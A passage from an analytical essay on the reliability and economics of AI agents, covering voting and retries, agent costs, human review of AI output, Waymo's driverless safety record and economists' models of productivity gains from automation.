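They also had to deal with shared errors. They threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time. Without this rule, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce. Even with it, one move took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

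Requesting one move at a time keeps the work affordable. By the paper's formula, the total cost then rises only slightly faster than the number of moves. If each request covered 1,000 moves, the whole puzzle would cost about 2.7 times as much, because long answers seldom match exactly. With 10,000 moves per request, it would cost about 22,000 times as much.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every move has one right answer, the whole situation fits in a few lines, and the model is told the strategy. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could also measure the error rate in advance. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan rather than come up with one, and they leave open which important problems can be split up this way.

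A stronger objection is that a short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly. Firms that can describe their work this precisely have often automated it already. The method is more promising for work that ordinary software can't do but that divides into small, comparable answers, such as reading the date, supplier and total from handwritten invoices, but it offers much less for work such as planning a merger.

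### Giving an agent more time

A firm can also let one agent keep improving its work. ByteDance's Seed team tested this in *EdgeBench* (2026), with 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, optimization and professional work. Experts needed 57 hours per task on average, and agents had 12. Agents could submit their work to a hidden judge as they went and use the feedback to improve it. These are the average scores out of 100 for the two best models:

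| Hours worked | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 |

The average scores closely follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

score = ceiling / (1 + (midpoint / time)^β)

Fitting this curve to Opus 4.8's scores in the table gives a ceiling of about 54. On that curve, another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points. Scores from longer runs of up to 72 hours, on fewer tasks, followed the same general shape.

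These scores include credit for partial progress on tasks that the designers chose because no current agent could get full marks, so they can't be read as success rates or converted into a number of nines. They show that the benefit of extra time shrinks quickly, and that a better model can help more. GPT-5.4 took 12 hours to reach 39.3, and Opus 4.8 almost matched that in two. On a subset of 18 tasks, the improvement that the best agents made in two hours doubled about every three months.

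*EdgeBench* also compared one long run with repeated fresh starts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours straight and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. An agent that remembers its mistakes therefore does better than the simple retry arithmetic suggests, provided it gets feedback that identifies them.

That feedback can be expensive outside a benchmark. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, which rose from 42.8 to 67.0. An automatic judge can score 224 drafts for very little. OpenAI estimated in GDPval that a human review costs $86, so having a person review every draft would cost more than $19,000.

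### Are agents getting more expensive?

If longer time horizons come from spending more on each task, the trend could show what is possible long before it is affordable. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examined this using a METR chart of the horizon each model reached at different levels of spending. Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, to get an hourly rate comparable with a wage.

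At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 for work that would take a person an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities, where Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks and failed half of them.

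Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. But he notes that the chart covers few models, and that METR estimated the prices of the most expensive ones from the prices of o1, an older and costlier model.

A later analysis of METR's data came to the opposite conclusion. For tasks near a model's 50% horizon, successful runs cost around 3% of the human cost, and that share wasn't rising. GPT-5's successes on one-to-two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29. Ord's method gives much higher figures because it divides the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon by the horizon itself, even though that limit has to be high enough for successes on much longer tasks, which help to raise the horizon.

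The later method has the opposite bias, since the tasks that agents complete are probably the cheap ones. But the cost ratio showed no upward trend when the analysis included failures, and horizons grew almost as fast when it counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of what a human would cost. Spending is therefore unlikely to explain most of the growth in horizons.

The cost of reaching a given ability has also been falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This estimate mainly concerns training, and the price of running a model could fall faster or slower. If it fell at the same pace, GPT-5's $120 an hour would become $20 after a year and about $3 after two. An agent that cost ten times as much as a person at release would cost the same as the person in about 15 months. So even on Ord's figures,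 high costs seem more likely to delay automation than to prevent it.

Simply making models bigger would be a hopeless way to add nines. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that halving a model's error takes a million times as much computing. Each nine is a tenfold cut in error, or about 3.3 halvings, so it would take about 10^20 times as much. That error measures how well a model predicts text. Agents' failure rates on real tasks have fallen far faster, because developers have improved training methods and taught models to reason and use tools.

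### What OpenAI's researchers spend

Some users already spend large sums on agents. In late March 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of computing a day, according to the investor Tunguz. By mid-August the median was over $600 and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 a day, according to OpenAI. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, Epoch AI) found a similar rate of growth. By November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026).

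These figures value the computing at customer prices, which may differ from OpenAI's costs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes the gap between the median and the heaviest users as a sign that only a few people are comfortable running many agents at once.

The cost of each successful task could have risen or fallen. The median researcher's spending rose about 40-fold in under five months, while success on two-to-four-hour tasks only doubled between March and October. But researchers were also handing over far more work. By August, OpenAI's research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI could show whether the cost per success rose or fell by publishing total spending on each type of task alongside the number of successes.

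If an hour of human work costs $150, a researcher who uses $600 of computing a day has to get four hours of human work out of it to break even. Someone who uses $23,000 a day has to get about 153 hours, or 19 working days, out of each day's computing. That is plausible only if the agents do a lot of useful work in parallel, or if OpenAI is willing to pay far more than an ordinary wage for speed.

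### Does the cost explode on longer tasks?

*Agent Economics* (2026) argues that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows linearly. It assumes that the agent starts over after every failure, has a 50% horizon of five hours, and takes 80 steps per hour of human work at $0.22 a step, while a person costs $150 an hour. Under these assumptions, an eight-hour task costs half as much with an agent as with a person, and a 40-hour task costs 40 times as much. Cheaper computing barely helps, because it lowers the cost of each attempt but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially.

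The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed hazard rate. *The Half-Life Tax*, a calculator for the same model, lets users replace the constant hazard with a falling one. The table below applies the model's prices to today's 27-hour horizon, using the three curves from earlier. The last column adds a person who spends 20% of the task's length checking each attempt.

| Curve | Cost of a 216-hour task compared with a person | Longest task worth delegating, with free checking | With human checking |
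|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 30 times | 83 hours | 45 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.3 times | 177 hours | 63 hours |
| Log-logistic | 0.8 times | 282 hours | 66 hours |

The cost of a success grows exponentially with task length only if the hazard rate is constant, and that assumption fits long tasks worst. On the log-logistic curve, doubling the length of a long task multiplies the cost of a success by about 3.6. That is faster than a person's wages would rise, but slower than exponential growth.

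Checking affects the limit more than the choice between the two better curves does. It cuts the log-logistic limit from 282 hours to 66, and even if computing were free, the limit would rise only to about 135 hours. All the limits in the table are too high if there are some tasks the agent can never complete, because it could retry those forever.

The assumption that an agent starts again after every failure is also pessimistic. *Agent Economics* estimates that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces would cut its cost from 4.3 times the human price to between one and two times. A firm can also wait for horizons to lengthen. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, a task eight times as long as today's horizon will be within it in about 11 months.

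### What human checkers miss

Human checking becomes less worthwhile as agents improve, because people are bad at spotting rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for targets in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

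Suppose reviewers of AI output miss errors at the same rates and each review costs $86, as in GDPval:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs | Cost of review per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | $185 |
| 10% | 16 | $1,020 |
| 1% | 3 | $12,300 |

When the agent's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, it makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that go undetected falls only to about a fifth. Catching an error costs 12 times as much. A firm that loses $2,000 per undetected error should stop checking somewhere between the last two rows of the table, while one that loses $50,000 should keep checking.

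Reading a contract is very different from glancing at a picture, so the exact rates may not carry over. Airports counter the problem by adding fake weapons to some scans, which keeps staff alert and measures how much they miss. A firm could plant known errors in AI output in the same way, though this would take up some reviewing time.

Using people to verify each nine is also expensive. By the earlier rule for clean audits, 95% confidence in a 99% success rate takes about 300 audits without an error, which cost roughly $26,000 at $86 each. A 99.9% rate takes 3,000 audits and $258,000, and a 99.99% rate takes about $2.6 million, even if the reviewers never miss an error. A large insurer could spread that cost over millions of claims, but a small law firm couldn't, and would have to trust tests that others ran on work that wasn't its own.

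### Cheap, expensive and unavailable nines

A further nine costs least where a machine can check the result almost perfectly. For example, a proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a program can check bank payments against invoices. If the agent succeeds even occasionally on every task of this kind, a firm can add several nines by paying for a few retries. The same is true of software that only has to pass thorough tests, but much less so of code that other programmers must be willing to maintain.

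Adding a nine of reliability is expensive where only an expert can judge the work, as with contracts, audits and medical advice. The first nine may be worth paying for, because errors are common enough for reviewers to find. After that, most of the money is spent on reviewing work that is already correct. In these jobs it will often be cheaper to wait for a better model than to add another nine to the current one, though someone still has to establish how good the new model is.

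For some work, neither retries nor votes can add another nine of reliability. An agent can't find a fact that no source contains by trying again, and nobody can grade a five-year plan when it is written. Retries and votes also can't fix mistakes that every available model makes. Fixing those requires a new model, new information, or a person who knows something the models don't.

Nobody has measured how much of the economy's work falls into each group. A good start would be to run several companies' models many times each on a few thousand real tasks, have experts grade the results, and measure the share of tasks that every run gets wrong. Firms could buy most of the reliability they need with today's models if that share were one in ten thousand, but they would have to wait for better models if it were one in fifty.

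## How long driverless cars took to become reliable enough

Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and 11 years later the public could first ride in the cars without a driver. The project is now Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars crash less often than human drivers do, but in late 2026 they still cover only parts of 14 US cities. People who think unreliability is a temporary brake on automation cite the safety record, while those who expect it to last point to the long wait.

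### From demonstrations to public service

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, dates the first demonstrations of driverless cars to the 1980s. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he described a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986, and a ride he took around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The ride was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close.

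A flawless ride is weak evidence that a driverless car is reliable, because even a bad driver gets through most short trips. *TeraSim* (2025) tested open-source driving software in a simulator that gave it perfect information about its surroundings. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average person. At that rate, it would complete a ten-mile demonstration without crashing 96% of the time, but it would need more than three tenfold reductions in its crash rate to match a human driver.

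Waymo did most of its early driving with a safety driver ready to take over. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles this way in 2019, but only 65,000 miles without a safety driver between January 2019 and September 2020, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. The driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023 (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In February 2023, Waymo reported on its first million driverless miles (Waymo, 2023). By June 2026 the total was 271 million.

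Two competitors didn't get that far, because a single crash was enough to end each one's programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Forecasts were still too optimistic after Waymo's service began to grow. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million by early 2026. In February 2026 there were just over 400,000. Rides had been doubling every five months, but in the ten months after April 2025 they grew at a rate that would double them in 15 months.

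Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company has about 4,500 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

### Early measures of failure

While cars still had safety drivers to take over, the usual measure was miles per disengagement, or how far a car drove before the person took over or the software gave up control. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a figure of 29,945 miles for 2020, which is Waymo's result in California. For comparison, human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles. But most disengagements wouldn't have ended in a crash, and a company can improve its figure by testing on easier roads.

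Crash counts from those years are just as hard to interpret. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found one crash per 42,017 test miles between 2014 and 2017, compared with about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. But California made companies report every crash that caused any damage, while drivers don't report many of their minor crashes. When two researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police, they found that Google's cars had crashed 64% less often than human drivers.

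That crash record looks almost as good as Waymo's driverless record today because the safety drivers prevented some of the crashes. Similarly, a firm that measures an office AI's errors only after an employee has corrected its work learns little about what would happen without the employee.

### Crashes without a driver

The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. The researchers took human crash rates from police records in the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They raised the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries was 85% lower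 than the human rate, and its rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92% lower.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271 million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the report on each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

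| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS: serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| IIHS: any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two sets of results agree fairly well, but the human crash rates they use as benchmarks can differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold gap. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's method gives more weight to dense central streets, where people crash more. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate in San Francisco was only 35% lower than that of human drivers.

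The injury figures also make Waymo's driving look somewhat better than it is. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's sample of crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were in one about every 45 million miles, so Waymo's 50 million miles without one could easily be luck. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people in this respect. Waymo didn't have that many driverless miles until 2025.

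### Better driving or an easier task?

Part of the improvement is clearly better driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 72 single-vehicle injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had two. For rear-end crashes, the estimate for human drivers is 169, and Waymo had 88. In most of IIHS's rear-end cases, the Waymo was the car in front. Easier roads should reduce both types, so the much larger drop in single-vehicle crashes, which depend mainly on the car's own driving, is hard to explain without greater skill.

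*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the latest cars with modern safety features and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so newer vehicles don't explain its advantage either.

But Waymo also made the task easier. Its cars use many expensive sensors and, according to Quartz (2026), drive only on roads that the company has already mapped. During the IIHS study, Waymo offered no driverless passenger rides on freeways, and nearly half of its cars' crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists service areas for 12 cities that add up to about 1,500 square miles, or 0.04% of US land.

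Remote staff can also help the cars. Karpathy suspects that companies have moved the driver's job out of sight rather than eliminated it, but says he doesn't know how Waymo works. Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 people were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, and that they give advice rather than steer. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride. If the cars average 15 mph, people would need about 267,000 hours to drive Waymo's four million weekly miles. The remote staff work about 4% as many hours. Chinese regulators long required one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

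Removing most of the driving labour hasn't necessarily made the service cheap. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's cars weren't yet economical, given the cost of building and running them. Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in September 2026 to pay for expansion. Hubbard reports that its cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

Waymo's problems after it relaxed the limits are the clearest sign that they mattered. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from state freeways after three drove into closed construction zones and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled its whole fleet. In June, it had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars over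 construction zones.

Fixing a known fault can be difficult too. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later, federal investigators found that most reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. These failures show up in crash statistics only if somebody gets hit.

### The march of nines

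Karpathy attributes the long wait to a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." Karpathy recalls that the team got through perhaps two or three nines in five years at Tesla.

A constant time for each extra nine of reliability is less pessimistic than it sounds, because the simplest forecast based on task horizons also implies one, of about 13 months. Tesla's pace works out at 20 to 30 months per nine. An agent that needs three more nines would be ready in early 2030 on the horizon trend, and between late 2031 and mid-2034 at Tesla's pace.

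The same work could also take less time. If AI doubles the speed of AI research, a nine of reliability that used to take two years of engineering might take one. But collecting evidence from real roads wouldn't get any faster.

Waymo's public record isn't a good test of the rule. Between the 56.7-million-mile study and June 2026, its reduction in pedestrian injuries compared with human drivers went from 92% to 93%, and its reduction in motorcyclist injuries stayed at 82%. Further nines may be getting harder to reach, but Waymo was also moving into new areas, and a company whose cars already crash less than human drivers may gain more from serving another city than from making its cars even safer.

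### How office work differs

A moving car can't try a left turn five times and keep the best attempt. Most office work can wait for another attempt or a review, so the earlier calculations about retries and checking apply to contracts and code but not to driving. The exceptions are jobs where a mistake takes effect at once, such as releasing a payment or advising a caller. Karpathy thinks important software is comparable to driving, because one faulty line can leak millions of people's personal data. But programmers can test software before release, so the comparison holds only for faults that testing misses.

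Patel suggests that language models already have much of the common sense that driverless cars lacked. Learning a new office job might then be like taking a working car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take a decade. Waymo's expansion gives this some support. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company was adding that area within a week. That is about a sixth of the area it served in September. The trouble on freeways suggests that a new kind of situation is harder than a new place. Karpathy doubts that models already have as much common sense as Patel thinks.

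Software also spreads much faster. Waymo has to buy and equip each car it adds, while an AI company can serve another copy of its model within minutes if it has the computing power. Karpathy accepts this, but expects law, insurance and public attitudes to slow office AI as well. So the six years since Waymo opened in Phoenix are weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt a reliable agent, and the years before 2020 are more relevant.

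Driverless cars, however, had the advantage of clear feedback. A crash is obvious, the car's sensors record it, and engineers can replay it. AI could take longer to become reliable enough for office work where mistakes rarely come to light.

### Evidence for a temporary or a durable brake

The record is strong evidence that unreliability won't always keep a person in charge. Even in a task where mistakes can kill and nobody can retry, Waymo removed the driver and ended up with fewer injuries. Its software wasn't perfect, but Waymo chose roads the software could handle and kept a few people available for situations it couldn't.

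The history of driverless cars is also strong evidence against using a demonstration to predict when automation will arrive. About six years passed between Karpathy's perfect ride and a public service in one city. For office work with immediate, irreversible consequences, six years is a reasonable first guess at the gap between an impressive demonstration and limited unsupervised use, though faster AI research could shorten it. The gap should be much shorter where firms can test results before using them. Driving offers no useful estimate for work whose quality nobody can judge.

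The way driverless service spread is probably a better guide to other automation than its dates. An accounting firm could similarly let an agent handle domestic invoices alone, keep staff on call for the ones it flags, and add foreign invoices later. By Karpathy's standard, self-driving will be finished when people no longer need a driving licence, so unreliability is still holding it back after 40 years. But Waymo's passengers stopped needing a driver in 2020, and accountants could likewise lose much of their routine work long before an agent can do the whole job.

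## How much automation and output does added reliability buy?

Economists' forecasts for AI range from under 1% more productivity over ten years to economic growth of 15% a year by 2030. Reliability explains only part of that range. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9%, for example, automates only the tasks for which reliability was the remaining obstacle, and the effect on output depends on how much work people still have to do afterwards.

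### Which tasks an extra nine automates

In the earlier break-even examples, delegating a checked job saves money if the model's success rate is above 74% when an undetected error costs $2,000, or above 98.5% when it costs $50,000. Improving a model from 90% to 97% therefore doesn't change whether firms delegate either job, because both rates are above the first threshold and below the second.

How quickly automation spreads depends on where these thresholds lie. Imagine a payroll company that can tolerate few mistakes and an advertising agency where most mistakes do little harm. Each has 100 tasks of equal value.

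| AI's success rate | Tasks automated at the payroll company | Tasks automated at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 60 |
| 99% | 20 | 85 |
| 99.9% | 80 | 95 |
| 99.99% | 95 | 99 |

If each added nine of reliability takes 13 months, the payroll company automates 15 more tasks in the first 13 months and 60 in the next 13. Its need for staff would change little for about a year and then fall sharply, even though the model improved steadily. At the agency, the big change came before the model reached 90%, and three more nines automate only 39 more tasks. A whole economy mixes many kinds of firm, so it should change more smoothly than either, but nobody has measured its distribution of reliability thresholds. Insurers' records of what past mistakes cost would be a good place to start measuring it.

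Output also responds later than automation does, so greater reliability would raise the number of automated tasks well before it raised measured productivity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes as the machine keeps improving. For the $100 job with $2,000 at risk, the AI costs about $100 at 74% success and $54 at 90%. At 99% the firm can stop checking the AI's work, and the cost falls to $25. At 99.9% it falls to $7.

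Jones and Tonetti assume that a task never goes back to people once a machine does it. That assumption is reasonable over decades, but in the short run firms can misjudge how often an AI fails or how much its failures cost. One of the ways AI changes jobs, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), is "quality-driven reversion", in which firms undo automation that proves too unreliable. Early adoption figures can therefore overstate how much automation will last.

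### Acemoglu's calculation

Skeptics usually start from a calculation by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving raises the economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by the affected tasks' share of GDP:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving

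Acemoglu's figures are 19.9%, 23% and 14.4%, which multiply to 0.66% over ten years. The 14.4% is the product of a 27% saving in labour costs and labour's 53.5% share of the costs of these tasks. The 0.53% estimate mentioned earlier comes from the same method with smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

Greater reliability would first raise the 23% figure. That figure came from a study of where computer vision systems would cost less than the workers they replaced, so it doesn't measure how reliable language models are. Raising it to 80% lifts the ten-year gain to 2.3%, or less than a quarter of a percentage point a year.

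But if firms can stop checking the AI's work, they also save more on each task. The table shows what happens when the other inputs change too. The last row gives the assumptions of two other economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, as listed in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for this formula.

| Assumptions | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
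|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More tasks worth automating | 20% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% |
| Much less checking as well | 20% | 80% | 80% | 6.8% |
| More tasks exposed as well | 50% | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| Aghion and Bunel's | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

With exposure fixed at 20%, even an AI that did every exposed task perfectly and at no cost would add only about 11%. To add more, AI would have to take on more kinds of work, such as jobs that also involve talking to clients or handling objects. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* already puts exposure at 40% of labour income, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. The larger gains in the table are rough estimates, because Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes.

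Economists also disagree about the savings. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's usage data that is about 16 times as large. In both estimates, AI affects work that accounts for 18–20% of wages, but laboratory experiments find that AI makes people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. People choose which tasks to give an AI, so usage data tend to cover the ones where it helps most. Counting review time can also greatly reduce these speedups, as it did in GDPval.

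The formula leaves out new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important channels. Acemoglu partly agrees about where large gains would come from. In an interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he called AI that lets people do entirely new tasks the real route to helping workers.

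In that June interview, Acemoglu still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over a decade, and expected about 5% of tasks to be profitably automated in the near term. He said that huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubted was near. By the autumn he conceded that AI had impressive capabilities, but called it "distorted intelligence" and compared it to a brittle house of cards that is more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that people already manage other people, who have distortions of their own.

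The evidence so far is mostly against the "house of cards" prediction about reliability. Agents have become much less likely to fail at tasks of a given length, both on benchmarks and inside OpenAI. Acemoglu's low estimate could still turn out right for another reason, if firms take most of the decade to reorganize around reliable agents.

### When one bad step spoils the product

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings task by task, but a mistake in one task can ruin the work done in all the others. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It multiplies the quality of every step:

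value of the product = value if perfect × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In many ordinary jobs, completing most of the steps doesn't produce most of the value. To adapt an example from Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a cook who follows most of a recipe hasn't made most of a dinner. If a product needs ten steps to go right, and ten people each do one of them correctly 99% of the time, about 90% of the products are good. Replacing one person with a machine that is right 90% of the time lowers this to about 82%.

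In the model, making one step more reliable also increases output more when the other steps are already reliable. Raising one step's success rate from 90% to 99% saves nine products in every 100 if the other steps are perfect, but only four or five if the other steps ruin half of the products. An organization with many unreliable steps may therefore gain little from its first reliable agent, but the gain could be large by the time it adds the last one.

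Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that automating one task lets a worker do the others better, because the worker's time is limited. Suppose a job earns $1,000 if all three of its tasks go right and nothing otherwise. A worker who costs $150 gets each task right 80% of the time when doing all three, 82% when doing two, and 99% when doing one. A machine costs $120 per task. The table shows the firm's average profit per job.

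| Tasks done by machines | Machines right 87% of the time | 88% | 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **$362** | $362 | $362 |
| One | $315 | $322 | $376 |
| Two | $359 | **$377** | $522 |
| All three | $299 | $321 | **$525** |

At 87% reliability the firm buys no machines, and at 88% it buys two. Automating just one task is never profitable, because the worker improves greatly only when free to concentrate. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption, and it can happen even if machines improve smoothly. The numbers are invented to make the jump easy to see. Huang and colleagues' model, described earlier, also produces sudden jumps, but for a different reason.

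The example also shows that partial automation can make human work more valuable. When the worker does all three tasks, a one-percentage-point improvement in how often they get one of them right is worth $6.40 a job. When machines do the other two tasks, the same improvement on the remaining task is worth $7.74 if each machine is right 88% of the time, and $9.03 if each is right 95% of the time. The worker's pay can then rise if few other people can do the remaining task. But once the machines reach 96%, the firm replaces the worker, so rising wages in a partly automated job are poor evidence that the job is safe.

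Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other this way, the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

The order of tasks also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study firms that let AI do several steps in a row, so that a person checks only the final result. If each check costs $20, checking three scattered AI steps costs $60, while checking three in a row costs $20. A three-step chain comes out right only 73% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, but 97% of the time if each is 99% reliable. Better reliability therefore makes longer chains worthwhile, which removes more of the checks. Demirer and colleagues found that steps done by AI tend to occur together, and that jobs whose AI-suitable steps are scattered use AI less.

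### The tenfold limit

The same logic applies to the whole economy. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in every product, while the other 10% still takes as much human time as before. Each product then needs a tenth of the labour, so output per worker rises tenfold if all the freed workers move to the remaining work. Further improvement in the automated 90% can't raise it any more. Automating another 5% would raise the limit to twentyfold, a larger gain than the first 90% brought, and automating 99% in total would raise it to a hundredfold.

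Ten is the exact limit only if products need their tasks in fixed proportions. In practice people can make up for a scarce task to some extent by using more of an abundant one, as when a clinic uses cheap AI monitoring to manage with fewer nurse visits. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero the proportions are fixed, and at one no task is essential. If people start out doing all the work and are equally good at all of it, and h is the share that stays human, Jones and Tonetti's equations give

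gain if workers stay where they are = (1/h)^(σ/(1 − σ))

gain if freed workers move = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity σ | 90% automated, nobody moves | 90% automated, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. A laid-off programmer can't become a nurse in a month, so the first few years after a breakthrough should look more like the middle column of the table than the last one.

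Their most striking results are for an AI that is infinitely productive at some tasks and useless at the rest. Software is about 2% of GDP, and automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Perfectly automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by 18%. That calculation assumes the freed workers stay idle. If those workers doubled the labour in every remaining human task and nothing else changed, the same model would give a gain of about 48%.

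History supports the idea that some tasks are weak links that hold back everything else. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth didn't explode. They call this measurement "heroic" because it comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year.

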